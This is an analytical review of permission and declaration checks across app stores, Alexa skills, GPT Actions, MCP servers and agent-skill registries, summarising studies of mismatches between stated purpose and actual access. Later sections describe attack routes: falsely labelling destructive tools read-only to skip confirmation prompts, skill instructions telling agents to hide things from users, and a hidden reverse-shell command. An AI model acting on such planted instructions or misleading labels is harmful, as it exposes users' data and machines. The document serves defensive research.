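The rules are stricter for the most sensitive permissions. With a few exceptions, only the phone's default app for texts, calls or assistance may read text messages or the call log. The feature that needs this access must be so central that the app is "broken" without it, and the app's description must promote that feature prominently. Google also bars apps from requesting location solely for advertising or analytics. Apps that plan and carry out actions on their own may not use Android's accessibility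 service, which can read the screen and press buttons for the user.

For many of these permissions, the developer must complete a declaration form, which Google describes in *Declare permissions for your app*. The developer selects the app's core functionality from a list of supported uses and supplies a video of the feature and, if necessary, a test login. Google's staff then check whether that use requires the permission. The fixed list makes it harder to justify access with a vaguely worded purpose. The review can take several weeks, while an urgent update without the permission can go out within hours, which gives developers a practical reason to drop a permission they can do without.

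Google will extend this approach to contacts and precise location on 27 January 2027, according to its policy timeline. In announcing the contacts rule, Google (2026) named sharing and inviting as features that should use the contact picker. If the hiking app targeted Android 17 or later, it would then have to give up its contacts permission. For a single location reading, it would have to use a new button that grants precise location with one tap. An app that needs more than that, perhaps to record a whole walk, would have to justify it in a declaration.

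In February 2026 Google reported that it had prevented over 255,000 apps from getting excessive access to sensitive data in 2025, down about 80% from 1.3 million in 2024. Developers may have requested less access, especially since Google now warns them about permissions as they write code. Google may also have changed what it counts. Neither total measures how many over-requesting apps got through.

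### Privacy labels

Both stores display a privacy label, in which the developer summarizes what data an app collects and what it is used for. Apple's *App privacy details on the App Store* allows developers to change their answers at any time without submitting an app update, so a label can change when there is no new code to review.

Google reviews developers' answers in the Data Safety section, but says the review "is not designed to verify the accuracy and completeness" of those answers. It may take action when it learns of a discrepancy. Developers can pay an approved laboratory for a security review and display a badge, but that review may not check the answers' accuracy either. Omissions could be common, as they were in the permission rationales that Wang and colleagues tested, though developers must answer much more detailed questions for the Data Safety section.

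An accurate label can also omit access the app has. Google defines collection as sending data off the device, so an app that sorts the user's contacts on the phone can correctly declare that it collects none. Its definition of sharing excludes transfers to a company that processes data on the developer's behalf. A tool like *PrivacyAssist*, which compares permissions with the Data Safety section, will therefore raise false alarms if it treats every permission missing from the label as an error. Network traffic would show whether data left the phone, but not whether the recipient was processing it for the developer or for its own purposes.

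### Peer-group analysis

Stores have detailed data on millions of similar products, which outside researchers mostly lack. *Apples and Oranges* (Jana, Erlingsson and Ion, 2015) used such data to compare software with its peer group, meaning other software that users would expect to do the same job. It analysed more than a million Android apps and 44,000 Chrome extensions.

CHABADA had compared similar apps too, using a one-class classifier. Jana and colleagues rejected that kind of classifier because its verdicts are hard to explain to a developer. They counted unusual permissions instead:

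score = number of sensitive permissions p the app uses for which N(p) ÷ N < t

N is the number of apps in the peer group, N(p) is the number of those apps that use permission p, and t is a threshold. The researchers set t at 10% for Chrome extensions and 5% for Android apps.

Of five PDF readers for Chrome, two scored 0 and one, pdf-viewer, scored 3. One of its unusual permissions let it intercept web requests. It used this permission to serve advertisements, which it could have done with less access.

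The score treats all sensitive permissions as equally serious. Jana and colleagues also compared three extensions that notify users about Facebook activity. One could read the browser history, another the user's data on Facebook, and the third the user's data on every website. They present the first as an example for the other two to follow, but some people would rather share their Facebook page than their browsing history.

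Users' complaints are a poor substitute for such comparisons. One user reported a banking app to Google Play, demanding to know why it needed to take pictures, when it did so to process cheques. The researchers assumed that developers were careless, and they didn't try to catch those who tried to steal data.

### How Google Play's warning works

In August 2017, Google began showing developers a warning based on peer groups. The warning appears in a report of automated tests that developers can read before they publish an app. *Reducing Permission Requests in Mobile Apps* (Peddinti, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2019) describes the system and its first 19 months.

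The warning names the permission and states that less than a certain percentage of apps with similar functions use it. It adds that users prefer apps with fewer permissions and that unnecessary permissions can affect the app's visibility on Google Play. Developers can ignore the warning, but it will return with the next version if the permission is still unusual.

Google's own store categories were too broad for this purpose, since "Travel and Local" contains both navigation apps and hotel-booking apps. The researchers built narrower groups as follows:

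1. They took each app's name, category and description, translating them into English if necessary.
2. They gave every app a unique made-up word, and put that word in front of the name, the category and each sentence of the description.
3. They added a line containing the made-up words of up to ten related apps. Google worked out which apps were related from how often people looking at one app on Google Play clicked on another.
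4. They trained word2vec, a method that represents each word as a list of numbers (here 200) and gives similar lists to words that occur near each other. Chess and draughts apps end up close together because words like "board" and "piece" occur in both descriptions.
5. For each app, they selected the 150 to 200 nearest others.

They measured nearness by cosine distance, which is 0 for two lists pointing in the same direction and grows as they diverge. The closest app to Gmail was another email app, at 0.41. A messaging app was at 0.68 and a chess app at 0.85.

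Clicks alone would not have been enough, because people looking at a game may also click on a discussion forum about it, and new apps have no clicks. To test the groups, 17 Google employees rated how similar apps were to their three closest matches. Converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the ratings averaged 0.81 for the combined method, 0.79 for clicks alone, and 0.51 for a topic model of the descriptions. In a second round, which added matches from further down the list, the combined method scored 0.82 and clicks alone scored 0.66.

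Even that round covered only the 30 nearest apps, so it doesn't show how similar the other 120 or more were. An app with an unusual purpose could have many peers that do something rather different, which would make a permission it needs look odd.

At first Google warned a developer only if fewer than 1% of the app's peers used the permission, because the researchers feared that developers would learn to ignore frequent warnings. In September 2018 it raised the threshold to 3%. For an app with 200 peers, this meant Google would warn the developer if at most five of them used the permission, up from at most one.

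### What the warned developers did

Between August 2017 and February 2019, Google warned the developers of 19,215 apps about 28,446 permissions. Peddinti and colleagues compared these apps with two groups that received no warning.

| Group | Apps | Removed at least one permission | Permissions removed per app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual permission, warned | 19,215 | 59% | 2.7 |
| Unusual permission, not warned | About 12,000 | 45% | 1.7 |
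| No unusual permission, not warned | Over 1 million | 9% | 0.3 |

The 59% includes apps that removed any permission, whether or not Google had warned about it. Developers removed only 5,725 (20%) of the permissions named in warnings. Even if each of those came from a different app, no more than 30% of the warned apps removed a permission Google had warned about. Of the 11,289 apps that removed any permission, at least 5,564 removed only permissions that Google had not warned about.

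Peddinti and colleagues think the warning prompted developers to reconsider all their permissions. For example, only 29 warnings were about reading external storage, but 1,374 apps in the warned group dropped that permission. Some of these removals may have been ordinary maintenance, since apps change a lot in 19 months.

Developers removed the permission to list the user's accounts after 65% of warnings about it, but removed the camera permission after only 7%. A camera permission probably supports a feature that users would miss. Overall, developers kept 80% of the permissions they were warned about. These could include both justified requests and ones that developers didn't bother to remove, and the study did not separate the two.

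### How much the warning achieved

Apps that had an unusual permission but received no warning are the best available guide to what the warned apps would have done without one. Of the unwarned apps, 45% removed a permission, compared with 59% of the warned apps. The warning might therefore account for a difference of 14 percentage points, or about 2,700 of the 19,215 warned apps, far fewer than the 11,289 that removed a permission. Peddinti and colleagues describe the same difference as a 31% boost, because 59 is 31% more than 45.

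Google did not choose at random which developers to warn. The unwarned developers did not receive the test report at all, so they also missed its other advice. The two groups had similar proportions of popular apps but could have differed in other ways. Developers who use Google's testing service may update their apps more often and so have more chances to remove a permission, which would make the warning look more effective than it was. But the researchers suggest that the unwarned developers may have been unusually sensitive to bad press about permissions, in which case the comparison would understate the warning's effect. Their statistical tests make chance an unlikely explanation but can't correct for such differences.

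The 9% group is a weaker comparison because apps without unusual permissions probably have less to remove. Its low rate still suggests that comparing apps with their peers helps find those with unnecessary permissions.

Judging by the study, the warning probably persuaded some developers, but how many is uncertain. Google could have measured this by withholding the warning from a random sample. The researchers also estimate that the removals affected over 55 billion app installs, but they assume every user updated and count removals that would have happened without a warning. *Helping Developers with Permission Requests* (Peddinti, Taft and colleagues, 2020), a post on Google's security blog, repeats the 55 billion and nearly 60% figures without mentioning the unwarned apps.

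### When the peers over-request too

Peddinti and colleagues acknowledge that they can't detect an unnecessary permission if more than 97% of an app's peers request it.

The rule for issuing warnings makes the blind spot much larger than that. The warning appears only if fewer than 3% of peers use the permission. If 10% of torch apps read the user's contacts, probably none of them would get a warning. A single advertising library could cause this by adding the same request to many similar apps. Raising the threshold would catch more of these cases, but would also send more warnings to developers whose apps have a feature their competitors lack. The researchers recommend dynamic analysis for permissions that a whole group requests needlessly.

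Whether an app gets a warning also depends on what other developers do. Google recomputes the peer groups frequently, so a warning can disappear without any change to the app.

Developers could in theory flood the store with similar apps that all request the same permission. Peddinti and colleagues think developers have little incentive to do this, because only the developer sees the warning. The incentive would be stronger if a store used the comparison to rank search results, as Jana and colleagues proposed.

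### The rules of plugin directories

OpenAI runs a directory of plugins for ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. Anthropic runs one for Claude, and ClawHub is the marketplace for OpenClaw, an open-source agent. The main requirements of the three directories in late 2026 were as follows.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | ClawHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The plugin has a clear purpose and does what it promises | Descriptions match what the software does | Name, summary and content fit what users would expect |
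| Data | The minimum for the task, with no full chat history or precise location | Only what the function needs, with no access to Claude's memory or chat history | Credentials and permissions disclosed and in proportion to the purpose |
| Tools | A separate tool for each operation | Separate tools for reading and writing | Powerful tools allowed if the purpose explains them |
| Checks | Automatic scans, plus test cases for plugins with an MCP server | Automatic scan, plus functional tests for some MCP servers | Automatic audit of the submitted files |

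A model reads a plugin's text and acts on it, so these rules include some that app stores don't need. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* forbid descriptions that try to make the model prefer one plugin over another. Anthropic forbids hidden or encoded instructions, and instructions that tell Claude to fetch further instructions from elsewhere. A skill's author could use fetched instructions to change its behaviour after the review.

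OpenAI and Anthropic both require developers of MCP servers to label their tools. The label `readOnlyHint` marks a tool that changes nothing, and `destructiveHint` marks one that may delete or overwrite data. Claude can run tools labelled read-only without asking the user each time, but it always asks before running tools labelled destructive. A destructive tool falsely labelled read-only can therefore bypass that prompt. Anthropic rejects catch-all tools that can both read and write, since no single label would fit them.

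OpenAI has a third label, `openWorldHint`, for tools that deal with the public internet or arbitrary destinations. It roughly indicates who might receive the data, which an Android permission doesn't do. OpenAI no longer requires a written justification for each label. An automated review now looks for wrong labels, and developers can appeal.

According to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, the developer of a plugin with an MCP server gives reviewers a test account, a video, five prompts that the plugin should handle and three that it should not. For a plugin that searches notes, one of those three might be "Delete all my notes." These negative tests check the limits of the declared purpose, but the developer chooses them. A plugin that contains only skills needs no test cases, although OpenAI scans the skills automatically.

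After publication, OpenAI scans each MCP server daily and holds back tool changes that fail its checks. This is stricter than Apple's treatment of privacy labels. But the server runs on the developer's computers, so the developer could start storing or selling the data it receives without changing any tool's description.

Anthropic scans a submitted MCP server and by default lists it as a "Community" connector. It promotes some of the most useful connectors to "Verified" after reviewers test each tool. Such a test can show that a calendar tool returns the right appointments, but it can't rule out that the tool also sends them elsewhere. Anthropic tells users that verification "isn't a security audit".

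ClawHub comes closest to checking declared purpose against access. According to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, ClawHub's audit mainly checks whether a plugin's name, summary, metadata, requested authority and content fit together. It rates how much power a skill has and separately recommends how the user should respond. A skill that publishes posts might get a medium risk level and a recommendation to read the findings first, even if its access suits its purpose. The audit combines two scanners with an analysis of the whole package. One scanner can't inspect compiled Python files, so for now ClawHub rejects skills that contain them. The package analysis also considers context supplied by the publisher, which a dishonest publisher could use to explain away suspicious access.

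A written rule doesn't guarantee enforcement. For example, researchers have got rule-breaking voice skills through Amazon's Alexa certification. OpenClaw warns that passing a check doesn't guarantee safety.

Peer comparison could add a check that doesn't rely on the publisher's explanation. Jana and colleagues' research on Chrome extensions shows that it can work for plugins that declare their permissions. It could also suit some MCP servers, because OpenAI's submission package can list the OAuth scopes a server requests. A directory could then look for a calendar plugin that requests access to email when nearly all other calendar plugins do not. Skills have no such list, so a checker would first have to infer their capabilities. Their keyword-filled descriptions would also make them harder to group.

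## Data requests by voice-assistant skills, chatbot plugins and tool servers

Voice assistants and chatbots had third-party extensions before agent skills existed. Some hold permissions much like a phone app's, but they can also get data through conversation, either by asking the user or by receiving it from a language model that has read what the user wrote. Researchers who applied methods from mobile app research to these extensions usually lacked either the code or a permission list.

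### How a voice skill gets around a permission

An Alexa skill is a program that extends Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. (It is not an agent skill.) It runs in Amazon's cloud or on the developer's server, so outsiders can't read its code. Alexa turns the user's speech into a request, passes it to the skill and speaks the reply.

Suppose a horoscope skill wants the user's first name. Amazon provides a permission for this:

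1. The developer declares the permission, and Amazon lists it in the skill store.
2. The user agrees to it in the Alexa app or on the web.
3. The skill retrieves the name from the user's Amazon account.

A skill can also get a user's name by asking, "What's your name?" *Dangerous Skills Got Certified*, by Cheng, Wilson and colleagues, describes how the answer reaches the developer. The developer defines a slot, a placeholder for one part of what the user says, and can give it a type such as `AMAZON.US_FIRST_NAME`. Alexa picks the name out of the user's answer and sends it to the developer's server. The store lists no permission for this, and the user sees no consent screen.

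Alexa's permissions mostly protect things people know by heart, such as their name, phone number and address, so a skill can ask for them aloud instead of requesting permission. Its requested access (R) can therefore be empty while the access it uses (A) includes the user's home address. A phone app can do something similar with a text box, but this matters less because nobody can type in a continuous record of their location.

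Skills can also collect data outside Alexa's permission system through account linking, which connects a skill to an account the user holds elsewhere. The sign-up page can ask for anything. In *SkillVet*, Edu, Ferrer-Aran and colleagues (2021) found 5,230 skills with account linking, twice as many as requested any permission. They went through the linking process for 70 of these, and 65 asked for personal data outside the permission system. Much of this may be routine, since most sign-up forms ask for an email address. GCSE Revision, a skill for school pupils in the UK, was more worrying. It had permission to read the user's name and email address, but also asked for a postal address during linking.

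### Questioning 30,801 voice skills

A checker without access to the code can still use dynamic analysis. Automated tests of phone apps press buttons, but a voice skill has none, so the tester must talk to it. If the skill doesn't understand an answer, the conversation may not continue.

Guo, Lin and colleagues (2020) built *SkillExplorer*, a tester that can hold a conversation with a skill. It uses grammar rules to work out what it can say to the skill, interpret the skill's questions and generate answers. They ran it on 28,904 Alexa skills and 1,897 actions, as Google called the equivalent programs for its assistant.

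Of these 30,801 programs, 1,141 (3.7%) asked for private information without following the stores' specifications for developers. Sixty-eight skills kept listening after the user told them to stop. Cheng and colleagues describe an attack that works this way, in which a skill says "Goodbye" but leaves the session open and records what people say next.

The 3.7% is probably an undercount. *SkillDetective*, a paper on a later testing tool, reports that SkillExplorer relied on hard-coded rules and could not analyse recorded audio or images, which skills increasingly used for their replies. SkillExplorer might also have missed requests for an address that came only after several exchanges. Even when a skill does ask for an address, researchers can't tell from the request what the developer does with it. With phone apps, they can often follow the data further by watching the app's network traffic.

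### Comparing voice permissions with privacy policies

Edu and colleagues used an approach like WHYPER's, but searched privacy policies instead of store descriptions, because Amazon requires a policy from any skill that collects personal information. In July 2020 they collected 199,295 listings from Amazon's stores in 11 countries. The listings covered 112,029 different skills, since many skills appeared in more than one store.

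Only 2,608 of those (2.3%) requested any permission, and most requested just one. The researchers compared permissions with policies by hand for the 1,758 available in English-speaking countries.

| Verdict | What the policy does | Skills |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Accounts for every permission | 1,010 (57%) |
| Partial | Covers only some, or only in general terms such as "personally identifiable information" | 306 (17%) |
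| Broken | Covers none, or is missing or unreachable | 442 (25%) |

Developers were worst at explaining requests for location services. Only 35% of these requests came from skills with a complete policy, compared with 73% of requests for Amazon Pay.

Edu and colleagues call the skills with incomplete policies over-privileged, but their comparison measures under-declaration (R − D), not whether a skill needs the access. One skill did seem to request more than it needed. Users had to provide personal details, such as their phone number or address, to hear information about a sales expert named Keenan.

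The researchers then automated the comparison. They labelled 10,409 sentences from skill policies, added examples from 350 Android privacy policies, and trained a separate classifier for each kind of data. The tool, also called SkillVet, matched the human verdict on 93.1% of 972 policies outside its training data. It discards any sentence that contains a negation such as "does not", so that "this skill does not need your email address" doesn't count as disclosure. But it also discards statements that the developer will not share an address, even though they imply that the developer has it. Errors in this filtering step caused 20 of the 67 wrong verdicts.

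A check that starts from permissions can't examine the 98% of skills that request none. Edu and colleagues talked to 100 randomly chosen skills that used neither permissions nor account linking. Of the 45 that held a conversation, three asked for personal information. With so few cases, the true share among conversational skills could be anywhere from about 2% to 18%. But three in 100 is close to SkillExplorer's 3.7%, and both are above the 2.3% of skills that requested a permission. More skills may therefore have asked for personal data aloud than through Amazon's permission system.

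### Submitting skills that break the rules

Amazon and Google both certify voice programs before publishing them. Cheng and colleagues tested this process over 15 months by submitting 234 Alexa skills and 381 Google actions, each written to break a rule on content or privacy.

Amazon certified all 234 skills. Google certified 148 programs (39%), and the other 233 never passed. The programs announced that they contained "policy-violating content for testing" and told the listener how to stop before presenting the most harmful kinds of content, such as hate speech. Amazon certified those skills too. The researchers removed the offending content once a program had passed, and deleted any data it had collected.

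Reviewers at a phone app store can analyse an app's code, but reviewers certifying a voice skill can only talk to it. The developer can also change the skill's code after certification without a new review, so even a reviewer who caught every violation would miss questions added later.

The experiment showed how easily a bad skill could get into the stores. To find out how many were there, the researchers tested 755 Alexa skills for children and found 31 that broke the rules. They found one among 114 Google actions for families.

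After Cheng and colleagues reported their results, Amazon replied that it had added certification checks. Google removed the children's action, dealt with a separate flaw in its systems, paid the researchers a reward and promised to keep improving its process. In their account, neither company mentioned reviewing skills again when the skills' code changes. Edu and colleagues also reported the problems they found, and 13% of these were gone by the time they submitted their paper.

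### What chatbot actions collect

In November 2023 OpenAI began letting people build GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that can include Actions. An Action's specification describes each input in ordinary language.

This specification is the closest thing an Action has to a permission list, but it has no fixed vocabulary. One developer may describe a location as "city, state (Required)" and another may write the description in French. For *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems*, Wu, Jaff and colleagues (2024) collected 119,274 GPTs and 4,592 Actions, with 40,261 descriptions of data. Because the wording varied, they had to convert the descriptions into standard data types before comparing them with anything else.

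1. They started from the data types that Google Play uses in its Data Safety section. Three people labelled 1,000 of the descriptions and added types that phones didn't need, such as security credentials.
2. For each remaining description, a program retrieved the five most similar labelled examples. GPT-4o used these to choose a broad category and then a type within it.
3. GPT-4o could not place 35% of the descriptions, so another model suggested new types for them and people reviewed the suggestions.

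The final list had 145 types and covered 92% of the descriptions. When reviewers checked 2,013 new classifications, about 92% had the right type. Many of the mistakes involved descriptions that were empty or covered several kinds of data.

Half of the Actions collected at least five types of data, and a fifth collected ten or more. OpenAI prohibited the collection of passwords and API keys (codes that give a program access to an account), but 9.1% of GPTs with Actions included one that collected security credentials. Most of these cases involved API keys, and only 0.7% of the GPTs collected passwords. One task manager told users that it needed their username and password for OAuth, which is designed to let users grant an app access without giving it their password.

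The researchers next compared each Action's data with its privacy policy. A language model picked out the policy's sentences about data collection, then checked every data type against them. The policies did not mention most of the data types. Wu and colleagues report that only 5.8% of Actions clearly disclose what they collect, though the researchers list some Actions as consistent on the basis of vague statements alone.

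The 5.8% may also be too low. In a test on 625 data items, the checker caught nearly 99% of the real omissions and contradictions. However, only 87% of its flags were correct, and it was right on 87% of items overall. If all three figures describe the same items, the checker wrongly flagged roughly half of the items that the policies did cover. An Action that properly disclosed five types of data would then have been unlikely to get a clean result. The finding that many Actions leave out a lot is more reliable than the exact percentage.

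Reading specifications has another weakness, similar to the problem with a voice skill's spoken question, because a field called "query" can carry anything. Wu and colleagues tried a GPT that suggests healthy recipes and contained two Actions. The recipe service received the user's ingredients and dietary preferences, while an advertising service received the user's whole message, including details about health. ChatGPT loads all of a GPT's Actions into the same context, the text the model processes, so data meant for one Action can end up with another. OpenAI's present directory rules tell developers not to collect full chat histories, but a checker who reads only the list of fields can't tell how much of the conversation a field will carry.

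### Comparing MCP tool descriptions with code

Many MCP servers have public code, so researchers could return to the kind of comparison Stowaway made for Android apps. But MCP has no fixed permissions to match function calls against, so they used language models to summarise what the code does and compare the summary with the author's description.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Don't believe everything you read*, compared the documentation of 10,240 servers with their code. Their tool, MCPDiFF, traces which functions call which others and follows each chain of calls from its starting point. A language model summarises what each chain does and extracts the features that the server's author describes in the README (the project's introductory page) and similar files. MCPDiFF then compares the summaries with the described features by meaning and measures how much of the code's behaviour the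 documentation covers.

| Share of behaviour that matches the documentation | Servers |
|---|---|
| All | 5,303 (51.8%) |
| 80–100% | 3,544 (34.6%) |
| 40–80% | 1,079 (10.5%) |
| Under 40% | 314 (3.1%) |

Li and colleagues count the last two groups, 13.6% of the servers, as substantial mismatches. One server that offered access to a stockbroker's services could place and cancel orders, but its documentation didn't mention this. Another was described as only reading from GitHub, a site for sharing code, but contained a function that changes user information. Substantial mismatches made up 22% of servers on mcpmarket and 11% on mcp_world.

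The 13.6% is best treated as a rough figure. Li and colleagues don't report how often MCPDiFF's verdicts agree with a person's. MCPDiFF treats any function that no other function calls as a starting point, and some of those may be leftover code that an agent can't reach. It also reads the README, which is written for people, while the agent's model receives a separate description of each tool. An author could explain the trading functions in one and omit them from the other.

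Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared the code of 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers with the descriptions that the model receives. They found mismatches in 1,907 tools (9.9%), and 35% of the servers had at least one. Another 2,170 tools had no description.

DCIChecker asks a language model both whether the description and code are consistent and whether they are inconsistent, because the answer depends heavily on the wording. On 400 cases labelled by people, the first question alone found only 47% of the real mismatches. The second found all of them, but 21% of its flags were wrong. DCIChecker has the model settle any disagreement between the two answers, which gave 96.0% precision and 97.5% recall.

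That recall is probably too high, because DCIChecker had already flagged half of the 400 cases. It had wrongly passed five of the other 200. At that rate, it would have missed nearly 400 mismatches among the 15,123 tools it passed in the full sample, which would make its recall about 83%.

The most common mismatch (35%) was a description of something the code didn't do. Li and colleagues had deliberately ignored such cases because a missing feature conceals nothing. That was reasonable for phone apps, where an outdated sentence in the store description gives the app no extra access, but it can be a mistake for agents. Shi and colleagues found a currency exchange tool that, according to its description, asked for the user's approval before submitting an order, but the code submitted the order straight away. A model relying on that description might not ask the user first.

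Undeclared side effects, such as changing files or sending data elsewhere, made up another quarter of the mismatches, or about 470 tools. One tool offered to convert a "local PDF file" but uploaded it to an outside service. Many of these faults probably come from careless writing. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026), a study of 10,831 MCP servers, found 3,449 that misstated what their tools' inputs mean.

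Both comparisons require the source code. When an MCP server runs on its developer's computers, a checker may see only the tools' descriptions and responses, as with an Alexa skill, and the developer can change the code at any time. An agent skill, by contrast, is a folder of instructions and scripts that anyone can open.

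## Scans of agent-skill registries

Researchers have downloaded thousands of agent skills and compared each skill's stated purpose with the contents of its files. Stowaway and WHYPER could start from an app's permission list, but skills have no such list. Each research team must therefore decide which parts of a skill count as its declaration, and the results depend heavily on that choice.

### How Behavioral Integrity Verification works

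*Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2026) describes a scanner, BIV, that uses the same vocabulary of 29 capabilities, in seven groups, for a skill's text and its code.

| Group | Capabilities | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 4 | Sending a web request |
| Files | 7 | Reading project files, deleting files |
| Running programs | 4 | Running a shell command |
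| Environment | 3 | Reading the computer's environment variables, which often hold passwords |
| Encoding | 3 | Compressing or encrypting data |
| Credentials | 3 | Reading or transmitting a password or key |
| Instruction-level threats | 5 | Telling the agent to hide something from the user |

BIV divides each skill into metadata, code and instructions. The metadata includes the name, the description and any other fields that describe the skill. BIV sorts text by what it does and ignores where it appears, so a line in the header that orders the agent to "always invoke this skill" counts as an instruction. The scan then has five steps:

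1. A parser reads the structured metadata fields and records the capabilities they declare.
2. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the metadata's prose and adds the capabilities it finds there. Steps 1 and 2 together give the declared set, D.
3. Code analysers search the scripts. In Python, they can follow data from a source, such as a file, through any encoding to a destination, such as a network call. In JavaScript and shell scripts they only match patterns within a single file, so they miss flows that run from one file to another.
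4. The language model reads the instructions and records the capabilities they call for. Steps 3 and 4 together give the actual set, A. BIV doesn't run the skill, so A here means what the files could make an agent do.
5. BIV compares the sets. A − D contains undeclared capabilities, and D − A contains capabilities that the author declared but that neither the code nor the instructions use.

A language model can report capabilities that aren't there, so BIV has three filters. It discards an answer that just repeats the list of categories, requires a matching quotation from the skill for every capability, and looks for relevant keywords near high-risk capabilities. The quotation rule removed 5.7% of the model's claims, including some that were probably right but misquoted the skill.

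### Mismatches in 49,943 skills

Wu and colleagues ran BIV on 49,943 skills from the OpenClaw registry and found 250,706 mismatches, of which 135,187 (54%) were under-declarations. They report that 80.0% of skills had at least one mismatch, counting only mismatches they could group with similar ones. The share rises to 91.0% when all mismatches are counted.

The direction of the error depends on whether a skill contains code, as a breakdown derived from the paper's counts shows.

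| | Undeclared capabilities | Declared but unused |
|---|---|---|
| Skills with code | 93,744 (68%) | 43,477 (32%) |
| Skills with instructions only | 41,443 (37%) | 72,042 (63%) |

In a skill without code, "declared but unused" means the description mentions something the instructions don't spell out. An agent might still do it, since a capable model doesn't need every step written out. These 72,042 cases are the least reliable part of the total, and the researchers' accuracy checks did not cover them.

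For the other mismatches, two people judged whether the evidence in a random 150 showed that the skill had the capability. Both reached a definite answer on 122, and the evidence supported BIV on between 88% and 98% of those. Support was lower from two language models not used in the scan, which upheld 74% and 49% of BIV's capability claims on a sample of 69 skills. Based on the judgments of a panel of three models, BIV found an estimated 65–70% of the capabilities present. The finding that most skills have some mismatch is therefore better supported than the exact percentage.

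### Oversight or malice

Wu and colleagues also sorted 163,754 of the mismatches by probable intent. Fifteen fixed rules classified 46% of them, and a language model classified the rest, using all of a skill's mismatches together as input. The researchers attribute 18.9% to adversarial intent and 81.1% to oversight, including 8,004 cases that the classifier labeled ambiguous.

Unit 42's *Trust No Skill*, a summary from the researchers' employer, Palo Alto Networks, recommends asking developers to correct their documentation in the 81.1% and reserving security review for the other 18.9%. That would be risky because nobody validated the intent labels.

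Some of the labels follow almost directly from the rules. The first rule classes any instruction-level capability as hijacking, which largely explains why 96% of undeclared capabilities in that group were labeled adversarial. Another rule classes credential access combined with outbound network traffic as credential theft. But a weather skill has to send its key to the weather service, and BIV can't distinguish that service from an attacker's server because it doesn't record where data goes.

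The overall split also understates how often BIV judged undeclared access to be adversarial. The 81.1% includes many capabilities that were declared but unused, which involve no hidden access. If every adversarial label applied to an undeclared capability, about 31% of the undeclared capabilities in the groups the researchers classified would have one.

Other evidence suggests that scanners raise too many alarms. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports that marketplaces' own scanners flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23.0% on skills.sh and 6.0% on SkillsDirectory. The researchers then checked whether flagged skills fitted the GitHub projects that contained them. Of 2,887 skill-repository pairs, only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. However, an attacker could build a plausible project around a malicious skill, and the researchers say there is no reliable set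 of known malicious skills to test against.

### Detecting malicious skills

BIV can also be used to detect malware. A language model reads the skill and BIV's findings and gives a verdict, and a fixed rule overrides a "safe" verdict if the findings are serious enough. This rule caught a skill for editing presentations that two Claude models had judged safe even after seeing BIV's findings. The skill had a command hidden on one line of a long script that tried every 30 seconds to give an outside computer control of the user's machine.

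The BIV detector scored an F1 of 0.949 on a test of 906 skills. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high. But the researchers generated 360 of the 404 malicious skills themselves, using two published attack methods. In the part of the test with real malware, BIV found 28 of 44 malicious skills and wrongly flagged 10 of 410 ordinary ones, for an F1 of 0.68. A language model without BIV's findings found only 14 of the 44 and wrongly flagged two ordinary skills.

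With so few real samples, BIV's true detection rate could be from about 49% to 76%. The samples may also be unrepresentative, because the source benchmark listed 157 malicious skills, but Wu and colleagues could retrieve only 56 and dropped 12 of those as probably harmless.

At these rates, if 100 of 10,000 skills were malicious, BIV would detect 64 of them and wrongly flag about 240 others. Like CHABADA, it is better suited to prioritizing items for review than to blocking them automatically.

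### How often authors list tools

Pandey and colleagues used a much narrower declaration, the `allowed-tools` field. In July and August 2026 they scanned 6,309 listings from skillsmp and ClawHub, leaving out the most and least popular skills. Of the 6,061 with a readable header, only 770 (12.7%) listed any tools.

An earlier study, *From Registry to Repository* (Gao, Baltes and colleagues, 2026), found similar rates. The field appeared in 15.0% of 13,206 software-engineering skills from the skills.sh registry and 12.5% of 16,244 such skills kept in software projects on GitHub. Individual collections can differ a lot. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) describes a library in which 100 of 163 skills list tools, but the library's own team wrote 131 of the 163, so the figure mostly reflects one team's practice.

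Skill authors have little reason to keep the list accurate, because its effect varies between agents. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), Claude Code applies the list, but Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, does not read it.

### How accurate the lists are

Pandey and colleagues checked the 770 `allowed-tools` lists against estimates of what each skill could do. A Claude model produced the estimates by reading every file in each of the 6,309 listings. By these estimates, half of the skills could run shell commands, 35% could read files, 31% could write files, 31% could send data over the network, and 13% could access credentials. The researchers compared five kinds of capability that both the lists and the estimates could express. They left out credentials and environment variables because `allowed-tools` has no entry for either.

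| Result | Lists |
|---|---|
| Matches what the skill can do | 166 (22%) |
| Only leaves out capabilities | 300 (39%) |
| Only includes unneeded capabilities | 147 (19%) |
| Does both | 157 (20%) |

Of the lists, 59% under-declared access and 39% over-declared it. Skill authors most often left out shell and network access, and most often listed file reading when the skill didn't need it.

The field lists tools that may run without asking the user, so the 59% shouldn't be read as a rate of misleading statements. An author may leave out the shell so that the user sees a prompt before each command, which is good practice, but the study counts that list as under-declared. Over-declared lists are a more practical concern because they remove prompts for tools that the skill doesn't appear to need.

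The share of lists that under-declared also differed between the marketplaces, at 88% on ClawHub and 31% on skillsmp. About three quarters of the under-declaring lists came from ClawHub. This may be because ClawHub's skills do more. Holzbauer and colleagues found scripts in 44% of them, compared with 12–16% of skills from three other sources.

### What happened in the sandbox

Pandey and colleagues also ran all but three of the listings in a sandbox, regardless of what the static scan had found. An agent using Claude Haiku 4.5 followed each skill while the sandbox recorded its processes, tool calls and network activity. For most listings, a Gemini model then assessed the record.

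Static analysis and the sandbox run often gave different results. At least one of them found a security risk in 3,339 listings, but both did in only 978. Static analysis alone found risks in 1,653, and the sandbox run alone found them in 708. The overlap was even smaller for malicious intent, which both methods flagged in 11 of the 336 listings that either flagged.

The results differ partly because the methods can observe different things. Static analysis reported unvetted third-party components in 703 listings, while the sandbox runs reported them in one. A script can name such a component without loading it during a short test. A sandbox can record data as it moves, while static analysis can only infer that the data might move. Most skills ran only once, so the sandbox missed any behaviour that depended on a different request.

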